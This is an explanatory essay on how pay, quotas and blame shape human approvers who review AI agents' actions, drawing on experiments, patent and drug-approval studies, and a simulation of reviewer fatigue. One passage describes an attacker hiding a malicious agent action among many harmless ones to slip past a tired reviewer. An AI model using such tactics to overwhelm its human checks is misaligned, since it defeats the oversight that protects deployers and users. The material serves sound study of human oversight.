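The model also assumes that approvers are self-interested, but many care about doing the job well or will have to live with the damaged database themselves. If that motivation is worth $1.50 a look, the employer has to make up only the other 50 cents, and the reward per right decision falls from $2,500 to $625. The reward still rises tenfold whenever the error rate falls tenfold. If the motivation covers the whole $2, no reward is needed. Some people evidently look without a bonus, since 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, though a few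 may have recognised it at a glance. Knowledge at Wharton advises managers that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

### Planted requests

Yin and colleagues propose planting test items, which they call sentinels. With probability ρ, the employer gives the worker a task in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong, and pays a bonus *b* if the worker corrects it. A worker who cannot tell which tasks are planted has the same incentive to check every task, and that incentive depends on ρ and *b* but not on how often the AI makes real mistakes.

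Suppose 2% of the requests in the example are planted. Each look then has a 1.6% chance of earning the bonus, so a $125 bonus covers the $2 cost of a look. The expected payout is also $2 per request, whether one real request in 100 is bad or one in 100,000.

Even then, careful review is expensive. If one request in 1,000 is bad, the employer spends $2,000 on bonuses for every 1,000 requests and stops an average of 0.8 bad ones, or $2,500 for each real catch. If the average bad request does less damage than that, the employer should not pay for careful review. If one request in 100,000 is bad, each real catch costs $250,000. At that rate, a deployer might reasonably stop asking a person to approve ordinary file edits.

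The scheme fails if approvers can recognise the planted items, because their incentive to examine an ordinary-looking request depends on how likely they think it is to be a test. If they can pick out some of the tests, so that this perceived likelihood drops from 2% to 1.6%, the bonus must rise to about $156. If they can pick out all of them, they have no reason to examine anything else. To make the tests realistic, Yin and colleagues suggest drawing them from the AI's own past mistakes, which look natural because they are real, and from good answers that the employer has altered, which are easier to produce in bulk but may have a recognisable style.

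Both are harder to arrange for agents than for the data-labelling tasks Yin and colleagues have in mind. A worker reviewing a queue of requests sees each one with little context, so an old mistake could pass for a new one. But a developer who has worked with an agent for an hour would probably notice a request unrelated to the job. The planted command also has to look as if it would run, but be unable to, as in Anthropic's study.

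Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on real survey and protein data but with simulated workers, who behaved as the theory predicts or, in one variant, responded more weakly. The budget savings of 70% to 80% that they report therefore depend on real approvers responding to the bonus as the simulated workers did, which the study did not test.

Airport security already plants test items in live work. Software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the screener finds out afterwards that it was a test. This shows that such tests can run alongside ordinary work, but not whether a bonus for passing them would make people more careful. A randomised reform of auditors' pay, also outside AI, gives more direct evidence on that question.

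### Bounties and false alarms

Instead of planting bad requests, an employer could pay the approver a bounty for each real one caught. The theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only pay based on whether the final decision was right. A bounty also depends on whether the agent's request was bad to begin with. In the example, a bounty of $2,500 gives the approver reason to look, at an expected cost of $2 per request. The table compares the schemes at two error rates.

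| What the employer pays for | Payment if 1 request in 100 is bad | Payment if 1 in 1,000 is bad | Expected cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right decision | $250 | $2,500 | Almost the full payment |
| A faultless batch (of 100 or 1,000 requests) | $442 | $4,434 | About $3.60 |
| Each real bad request caught | $250 | $2,500 | $2 |
| Each planted request caught, with 2% planted | $125 | $125 | $2 |

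However, when a worker receives the bounty depends on chance. A worker who answers 200 requests a day would receive $2,500 about once every six working days at the lower error rate in the table. At one bad request in 100,000, the bounty would be $250,000 and the average wait well over two years. Most people prefer steady pay, so the employer would have to offer more than these figures to get the same effort. Planted items let the employer pay smaller bounties more often.

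Someone also has to verify each catch. An approver who instructs the agent can easily cheat by steering it into proposing a dangerous action and then rejecting that action.

Bounties and planted items both risk encouraging false alarms. A data labeller who suspects a test still has to supply the right label, but an approver can pass by refusing the request. If 2% of requests are planted and the bonus is $125, an approver who refuses everything unread catches every planted item and earns an average of $2.50 per request with no effort. A careful approver earns $2 per request and spends $2 worth of effort on it.

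If the employer deducts about $2.55 for each harmless request refused, refusing everything becomes unprofitable. But an approver still gains by refusing any request that seems more than 2% likely to be a test, which would stop a great deal of legitimate work. A $25 deduction raises that threshold to about 17%. The deployer can choose the threshold by deciding how many delayed jobs it would accept to stop one bad request, but it must then pay someone to find out which refusals were mistaken.

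Paying approvers only when they correctly name the fault may be simpler. To be paid for refusing the deletion request, an approver would have to point out that the archive was incomplete, and someone who refuses every request without checking it could not do that. This makes the approver's task more like the labelling tasks for which Yin and colleagues designed their scheme.

### Three pay schemes in an experiment

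Employers could also pay for the checking itself. In Holstein and colleagues' model, a bonus of *k*/*r* for each right answer that a person works out alone exactly cancels the incentive to accept the AI's answer, where *k* is the cost of the effort and *r* is the person's chance of being right. If the effort costs $2 and the chance of being right is 99.9%, the bonus is just over $2. However, the employer must be able to tell whether the person worked out the answer or copied it.

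Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people online and randomly assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw an AI's suggested label and a rough indication of its confidence, then either accepted the label or classified the photograph themselves. The maximum payout was £1.80 in all three schemes.

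| | Flat reward | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra if the person had chosen to classify alone | None | 3p | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was low |
| AI's label accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to classify alone, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Answers that were right | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
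| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses changed pay by only a few pence but greatly reduced outright acceptance, by 1.59 standard deviations for the fixed bonus and 1.34 for the targeted one. Under the targeted scheme, people accepted the AI's label on 10% of the photographs that carried a bonus and 45% of those that did not, so they were responding to the money.

Accuracy hardly changed, with effect sizes of −0.10 for the fixed bonus and 0.09 for the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report both differences as highly significant, with a *t* statistic of about 5 for the targeted bonus. But an effect of 0.09 between two groups of 60 people would ordinarily give a *t* of about 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance. Their analysis weights participants by the precision of their results, which seems to have made the sample count as far larger than it was. The fall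 in acceptance is large enough to be distinguishable from chance even at the actual sample size.

The most encouraging result was on photographs where people tend to do better than the AI. Accuracy on these rose from 49.9% under the flat reward to 57.3% under the targeted bonus, an effect size of 0.25. A deployer would most want an improvement in cases like these, but again, 60 people per group are too few to establish one.

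People gamed the fixed bonus by choosing to classify a photograph alone and then entering the label the AI had already shown them. This took one more step and earned an extra 3p if the label was right. The 45.4% in the table includes some honest work, since people who think independently will often agree with a correct AI. But the rate was far higher than under the flat reward, with an effect size of 1.68. Some participants also described doing this, including one who wrote of solving tasks "in order to receive the bonus" even when the AI's recommendation was right.

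Participants under the targeted bonus reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 16 right answers per person under the flat reward, 17 under the fixed bonus and 15 under the targeted bonus. An employer who counted right answers per shift would have preferred the fixed bonus, even though people gamed it.

Deployers who pay approvers for visible signs of effort may not get careful review. Huang and colleagues calculate that rewarding observable checking would make more workers check, but their model assumes that the checking an employer observes is real. An approval tool can record whether someone opened a file or kept a request on screen for ten seconds. If deployers paid bonuses based on those records, approvers could open the file and wait ten seconds without reading it.

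The experiment otherwise differs from approving an agent's actions. Mistakes did no damage, and the researchers chose a third of the photographs because people tended to do better than the AI on them. An approver whose agent is almost always right has far fewer mistakes to find, so the same bonus might produce even more gaming and fewer corrections.

### Authority and attention

An employer can also change how much the person's effort matters to the final decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm in which a person and an AI each try to find out which project is best. The AI succeeds with probability *E*, and the person with a probability equal to the effort they choose. The person's favourite project may differ from the firm's.

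If the AI has the final say, the person's findings count only when the AI has found nothing, so the benefit of extra effort is proportional to 1 − *E*, where *E* is the probability that the AI finds something. If the person has the final say, the benefit is proportional to 1 − *E*β, where β is the share of the person's best payoff that they would still get from the AI's choice. In a simple case where *E* = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the person's effort is 0.10 under the AI's authority and 0.55 under their own. If the AI improves so that *E* = 0.99, these fall to 0.01 and 0.505. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, Athey explains that a firm might leave people in charge even where the AI would decide better, because being in charge gives them a reason to pay attention.

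An approver formally has the final say, but this helps less than the example suggests. The person in the model can choose a different project, while many approvers can only refuse and wait for the agent to try something else. Authority also makes no difference when β is 1, meaning the person is as happy with the AI's choice as with their own. And it cannot motivate someone who has no stake in the outcome, such as a queue worker who gains nothing from making a good decision about the deletion request.

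Athey and colleagues also find that a firm may want a less reliable AI, or even one whose choices the person dislikes, to keep the person working. This finding only weakly supports making a good agent worse, because in their worked example small improvements always help the firm once the AI succeeds more than half the time. In that example, though, a firm whose staff share its goals might do even better with no AI.

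Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, whose real test scores he had. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and he told them how accurate their AI was. Recruiters could earn up to $20 for accuracy on top of their hourly rate.

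Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds and followed its advice roughly half the time, while those with the 85% AI spent about 19 seconds and followed it nearly three-quarters of the time. This fits the prediction that people put in less effort when the AI is better. The two AI groups did not differ reliably in how often they clicked for more information, so the extra time may not have gone into gathering more facts.

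The extra time did not clearly improve their decisions. Recruiters with the worse AI were right about 75% of the time and those with the better AI about 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The group with the worse AI did better on a second measure, which gave more credit for confident right answers, but that difference was only marginally significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have scored 85% if recruiters had accepted all its advice. Their interventions lowered the score by about ten percentage points. Under Holstein and colleagues' rule, they should have accepted everything, since they were right only 72% of the time without AI. A bonus that made them work harder could have made the results worse. A deployer has most reason to pay for an approver's attention when the approver has information the agent lacks,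 such as what the user meant by "old".

Collins also doubts that the accuracy difference would replicate, though he is more hopeful about the differences in time and effort. He notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and that the other had performed "well" with "some mistakes". He suspects that people barely distinguish 75% from 85% and that the recruiters may have been responding to the wording. If so, a deployer could get approvers to look more closely by describing the same agent less favourably, without paying them more or making the agent less reliable.

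## How throughput targets change approval decisions

Employers who ask for careful review often also count how many requests an approver answers. A throughput target can change the approver's decisions by leaving less time for each request or by making the quicker answer more attractive.

Suppose a queue worker has 360 minutes a day for reviewing and a proper check takes 3 minutes. The worker can properly check 120 requests a day. If 600 arrive and the target is to clear them all, the worker has 36 seconds for each.

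How many bad requests get through depends partly on how the worker divides the time. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes and catches 80% of bad requests. A worker who properly checks 120 requests chosen at random, and approves the other 480 unread, catches 16%. Spending 36 seconds on every request instead could catch more or fewer. If faults are usually visible in the request text, 36 seconds may be almost as good as three minutes. If finding them means opening an archive file and comparing it with the orders table, the worker probably catches nothing.

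Throughput targets favor whichever decision is quicker, even when reviewers have enough time to check each request. Suppose a refusal takes four minutes longer than an approval. Each refusal then puts a reviewer more than one request behind on a target of 120 requests a day, and almost seven behind on a target of 600. This gives the reviewer a reason to approve a request that looks doubtful, even after checking it. If refusing were quicker, the same target would encourage refusals. Hiring more reviewers gives each of them more time but does not address this bias.

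### Patent examiners who lose time when promoted

The best evidence on how reduced review time affects decisions comes from the US patent office, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant it unless they can give a reason for refusing. An approver who must explain rejections but not approvals is in a similar position, although patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application.

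*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) covers 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Each step up the government pay scale cut the time an examiner was allotted per application by 10 to 15%. The table shows the hours allotted for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and how much more often examiners in all fields granted patents than they had at grade GS-7.

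| Grade | Hours allowed | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | | |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, so the result can't come from lenient examiners being promoted more often. They also controlled for office-wide changes from year to year. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners should not be receiving better ones. Examiners wait different lengths of time for promotion, so Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of promotion from that of experience.

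Across their main analyses, the grant rate rose by a total of 9 to 19 percentage points from GS-7 to GS-14, compared with an overall grant rate of 68%. They calculate that if every examiner had the hours of a GS-7, the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

Promoted examiners also seem to have searched less. The share of cited earlier work that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 points, from an average of about 55%. Rejections for obviousness, which take the longest because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents, fell by 4.4 points as a share of all rejections. These changes are small next to the rise in grants, and both measures are crude.

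The evidence that the extra patents were worse varies in quality. Owners of patents issued by GS-14 examiners were 22 points less likely to renew them after four years and 42 points less likely after eight. Frakes and Wasserman attribute this to weak patents added at the margin, but those can't explain the whole eight-year drop. If the grant rate rose from 57% to 76%, a quarter of the GS-14 patents would be extra ones. Even if nobody renewed any of those, the average renewal rate would fall by at most 25 points. Something else must also have lowered renewals, perhaps poorer work on patents that would have been granted anyway.

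A later comparison is more convincing. *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, Wasserman's written answers to a US senator, describes inventions whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Inventions approved by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those approved by GS-7 examiners. Extra patents of moderately lower quality could produce a gap of that size.

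The main objection is that supervision changes too, because the last two promotions in the table let examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague's review. Frakes and Wasserman correctly reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such change, but the table suggests that supervision matters as well. After allowing for experience, the promotions up to GS-13 cut examiners' time by 39% and raised the grant rate by 5.0 points. The last two cut the remaining time by only 15% and raised the grant rate by another 5.8 points.

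Supervisors may also have informally relaxed their oversight at the earlier promotions, but they would have had to do so suddenly and then slowly tighten it again, because grant rates jumped on promotion and then drifted down. GS-14 examiners with nine or more years at that grade had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than in their first year. Frakes and Wasserman think it more likely that examiners gradually learned to work within their new hours. Having less time probably explains a good part, but not all, of the rise in grants.

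*Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (Wilson-deGrazia, 2019), a thesis much of which was written while its author worked at the patent office, offers a more favourable explanation for why senior examiners grant more applications at the first response, which is one part of the pattern. It finds that they have mostly learned to amend an application so that they can allow it straight away. This saves time without lowering quality, although the thesis still finds a difference in quality between junior examiners and those at GS-14. The explanation concerns how soon examiners grant applications more than how often they eventually do.

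Targets can also encourage hasty rejections, as they do at the patent office. According to Frakes and Wasserman's online appendix, examiners have historically earned credits toward their workload goals at only two points, the first written response and the final disposal of the application. A quick, weak rejection earns the first credit and leaves the hard work for later. Wasserman reports evidence that examiners often write such rejections near deadlines, and that these applications then need more rounds of review.

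### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to deadlines since 1992, when it gained the right to charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. No such peak appeared before the deadlines existed.

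Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues explain that an agency might accept that risk because a missed deadline is immediately visible to everyone and may reduce the agency's funding, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and emerges years later.

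FDA staff disputed the finding from the start. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers in an earlier version of the study, published in 2008, and that an FDA official said most drugs are approved at or just before the deadline anyway. Carpenter then corrected some errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reported that, in the revised data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors in the records could change the ratio considerably.

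In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the later study with corrected data and more control variables, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli had been an FDA economist when the dispute began. Downing and colleagues (2017), however, did find a link in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, which covered 222 drugs and other treatments. Near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times as many safety events as other approvals, and products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as those with longer reviews. Easy cases probably finish early and difficult ones run up to the deadline, which would make near-deadline drugs riskier even if nobody rushed.

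Regulators also appear to rush when no formal deadline applies. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen, Gurun and Li report that 18.6% of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with an average of 7.4% for other months. Drugs approved in such surges had more adverse effects, although they did not appear more novel or harder to review. Regulators approved especially many drugs in December when they had approved few earlier in the year. For a deployer, this suggests that dropping a formal quota may not stop approvers from rushing if they still want to clear the queue before they go home.

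Carpenter and colleagues studied only approved drugs, so their results cannot show whether deadlines also produce hasty rejections. The results link deadlines to worse approvals, which is different from showing that hurried regulators approve more drugs than they otherwise would.

### When companies reward the quick answer

Businesses have provided cruder examples. In about half of US states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home, usually with a sworn statement from someone who has checked the loan records. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified in depositions that he signed around 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking the records himself. That is about one for every minute of a normal working month. GMAC called the problem procedural and maintained that the facts in the statements were accurate, but Stephan's signature gave the court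 no reason to believe they were.

In ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described software at the health insurer Cigna that flagged claims when the diagnosis did not match the tests Cigna would pay for. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that patients have already had their treatment by the time of the review. This answers the charge that the system withheld care, but does not address whether doctors read the claims before signing the denials.

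Managers at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay, told staff to keep patients' time in rehabilitation within 1% of an algorithm's forecast, according to STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023). Employees who missed this target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the forecast is only a guide and that it does not use the tool to decide coverage. Case managers had to justify their decisions only when they disagreed with the forecast.

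In these cases, companies left very little time for a decision and still recorded a human signature. None of the cases has a comparison group, so we can't tell from them how many decisions the targets changed.

### Longer queues and AI-use targets

Coding agents can lengthen a review queue without anyone setting a stricter quota. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (Faros AI, 2025) analysed data from more than 10,000 developers and found that teams with high AI use merged 98% more code changes, while the time changes spent in review rose by 91%. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams. The correlation may also arise because busy teams adopt AI sooner. Time in review includes waiting, so the increase does not show that reviewers read the code more carefully. If the number of changes doubles and reviewers' hours stay the same, each change gets half as much review time on average.

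Some employers also set targets for AI use. In September 2025 Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that AI wrote about 40% of the company's daily code and that he wanted more than half by October. He added that people have to review and understand the code. But a target for the share of AI-written code rewards accepting an agent's change and gives no credit for rejecting a bad one. Nobody has published a measurement of how the target affected Coinbase's reviewers.

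The problem is likely to get worse as companies run more agents at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

### Sending more requests to a tired reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how a deployer could make a system less safe by sending more requests to a human reviewer. In the simulation, a software guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and any action at or above a chosen threshold goes to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more dangerous actions, but also more harmless ones, which tire the reviewer before the next dangerous action arrives.

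In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would catch 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions and varied the threshold. Dangerous actions could get through if the guard let them run or the tired reviewer missed them.

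| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when all were sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan's test used a formula in place of a human reviewer. Turan wrote and labelled the actions, and an AI model scored the less obvious ones. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. Two-thirds of the actions counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The figures therefore don't show how many requests a real deployer should send for review.

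The model is more useful for showing when sending fewer requests would help. Each additional review has at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action, so extra requests do harm only by pushing more dangerous ones further back in the queue. Suppose the worker with 600 requests has a capacity of 120. By Turan's formula, a worker who receives all 600 catches about 39% of the bad ones. If software instead selects 120 for review and lets the rest run, the worker catches every bad request among those 120. This is safer only if the selection contains more than 39% of all bad requests, whereas a random selection would contain 20%.

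Anthropic's test with planted commands showed that real reviewers are much less reliable than those in the model, even when fresh. A shorter queue doesn't guarantee scrutiny either, since Yan's participants were no stricter when they had fewer prompts to answer. This is consistent with Turan, because even the full set of 18 prompts may not have been enough to tire anyone.

An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review. When the guard sent 26%, the reviewer stayed fresh until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the attack succeeded 80% of the time under either guard.

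### Changing the target

The most direct remedy for a shortage of time is protected review time, which means the employer sets aside hours for checking and does not count them against the approver's other output. This matters especially for developers who approve their own agents' requests, because checking otherwise takes time from the work their managers measure.

Evidence from the patent office gives some reason to think the extra review time would pay for itself. Wasserman estimates that doubling examiners' hours would reduce the grant rate by about 19 points and save 0.56 rounds of review per application. At $2,500 a round and 430,000 applications a year, applicants would save about $602 million a year. Wasserman extrapolated from promotions, since nobody has doubled the hours. In separate work on secondary pharmaceutical patents, Frakes and Wasserman found that the benefits of closer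 examination greatly outweigh the costs. But a bad patent can be expensive for years, whereas most requests from an agent are harmless. Giving all 600 requests three minutes each would take five workers instead of one, which is hard to justify if many of the requests are for routine file edits.

A cap on requests is cheaper. If the worker receives at most 120 of 600 daily requests, they can check each one properly, but the deployer must decide what to do with the other 480. Letting them run is reasonable only if software is good at picking out the dangerous ones. Blocking them is safer but may stop the agent's work, and postponing them until the next day creates a backlog that the cap can't clear.

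The timing of the target matters too. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) points out that a quota with a deadline may encourage people to put work off, while continuous targets may remove flexibility that helps quality. Cohen, Gurun and Li suggest spreading drug approvals more evenly or holding some of those made in busy periods for a second review. A deployer could do the same with irreversible actions, for example by holding a deletion approved in the last ten minutes of a shift until a rested colleague has looked at it.

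Making approval and refusal take equal effort addresses the bias toward the quicker answer. The simplest way is to make refusing easier, by letting the approver refuse with one click, add a reason only if it would help, and leave the agent's next attempt to someone else. Requiring a reason for every approval would also equalize the effort, but writing 600 reasons at 15 seconds each would take 150 of the worker's 360 minutes, enough time for 50 proper checks. The worker would probably soon be pasting in the same sentence each time.

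The target should give equal credit for approving and refusing a request. If a refused request comes back in a new form, the second review should count separately. Otherwise, an approver who refuses a faulty deletion request has to review it twice to get the credit a colleague gets for approving it once.

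## How blame shapes what approvers do

Even with plenty of time and no quota, an approver may have a reason to approve a doubtful request. The argument goes like this:

- A refusal delays someone's work, and that person notices the same day.
- A wrong approval rarely causes harm that anyone notices.
- When it does, the approver shares the blame with other people, or the agent takes it.
- Approving is therefore the safer choice for the approver.

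Suppose refusing a request costs an approver the equivalent of $5 in explanations and annoyed colleagues, while taking the full blame for a harmful action would cost $2,000 in bonuses and reputation. If the company traces only one in four harmful actions back to its approval, and the approver then takes half the blame, approving a harmful action costs the approver $250 on average. The approver is therefore better off approving any request that seems less than 2% likely to be harmful. If a harmful action costs the company $50,000 and a refusal costs it $500 in delay, the company would want a refusal whenever the risk is above 1%.

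The consequences of a refusal for the approver depend on who is waiting. Developers who refuse their own agent's request delay themselves, and a second signatory who refuses has to face the colleague who signed first. A queue worker may never meet the person whose work has stopped, and loses little by refusing if there is no throughput target.

Whether anyone notices a wrong approval depends on the action. If an agent takes down a live website, the company knows within minutes, but if it deletes 42 orders after archiving one, the company may not find out until an auditor asks for the records. An approver who worries mainly about blame would check the website change more carefully than the deletion, even if losing the orders did more damage.

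The claim that others will share the blame is the most doubtful part of the argument. Companies and the public often blame the person nearest to an accident, and approvers who expect this may refuse too many requests rather than too few.

### Bail judges and the cover of a recommendation

Judges who set bail in the United States have an incentive to be too strict. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If the judge keeps someone in jail who would have caused no trouble, nobody can find out. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, builds a model on this difference. A judge in the model demands money for release when

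chance of misconduct after release × blame for it > chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone

Research that Albright cites fits the model. It found that judges became harsher after police arrested a local defendant from an unrelated case for a violent crime. An approver of agent actions can be in the same position. A database administrator who will be blamed for any lost data, and never hears about stalled projects, has good reason to refuse every deletion.

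Albright's main finding concerns what happens when someone else recommends the risky choice. Kentucky courts used a checklist that scored defendants from 0 to 24 on their risk of rearrest or missing a court date. Court officers could tell judges over the phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. Starting in June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, so a judge who already used the risk levels learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. If recommendations affect judges only by informing them, that judge's decisions should not have changed.

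Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the comparison group. Release without money bail rose by 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that rise could have come from new information, because the law also required discussion of the risk level, which judges had used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

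Albright favours the explanation that the recommendation gives judges cover, because a judge who follows it can point to the legislature if the defendant commits a crime. But the study measured only decisions, so judges may instead have deferred to the legislature or avoided having to give a reason, which the law required for overriding the recommendation. Giving a reason took little effort, since a phrase like "flight risk" was enough. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) gives some independent support for Albright's explanation. It drew on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to manage competing pressures on them.

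An agent's approval request is also a recommendation, because the agent has already chosen the action. The request probably gives approvers less cover from blame than a law does, since few managers would accept "the agent suggested it" as a defence. A "low risk" label from the vendor's or the employer's own safety software would give more cover than the request. If Albright is right about cover, such a label would make approvers more lenient even if it gave them no new information. A "high risk" label should make them stricter, because an approver who ignored it would have no excuse.

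### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation by shifting blame to the nearest human operator.

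Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error, and the presidential commission that investigated it wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

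Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that only they were blamed. The designers had built a control room that hid information the operators needed. Managers had left a filter in service that had been clogging for weeks and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

Elish's most recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible manslaughter charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

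Elish picked a few famous accidents, so her work can't show how often operators take the blame. Research on how people divide responsibility is mixed. According to *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022), outside observers such as managers may overestimate how much the user of an intelligent system contributed, and blame users who were right to trust it. But the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that people saw users as less responsible for a racially biased outcome when an AI had contributed to the decision.

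Approvers' behavior depends on the blame they expect when they answer a request. An approver who assumes the agent will be blamed has little reason to check the request, and severe punishment afterwards can't change that decision. The punishment may frighten colleagues into checking more carefully, but if they can't see the archive file either, they can protect themselves only by refusing.

A moral crumple zone also weakens the incentives of the vendor and the deployer. If both can blame the person who clicked yes, neither has much reason to pay for a better approval screen, such as one that shows how many rows a deletion will remove.

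### Does accountability make people check?

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone. It is milder than liability and easier to study. Skitka's *Automation* shows how large a problem accountability would have to overcome. In a simulated flight task, 40 students had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond, while another 40 had only the gauges and a map. The students with the aid knew it could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

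The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%, but their doubt evidently did not make them check it.

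Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in 2000, using a similar task. People who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their answers.

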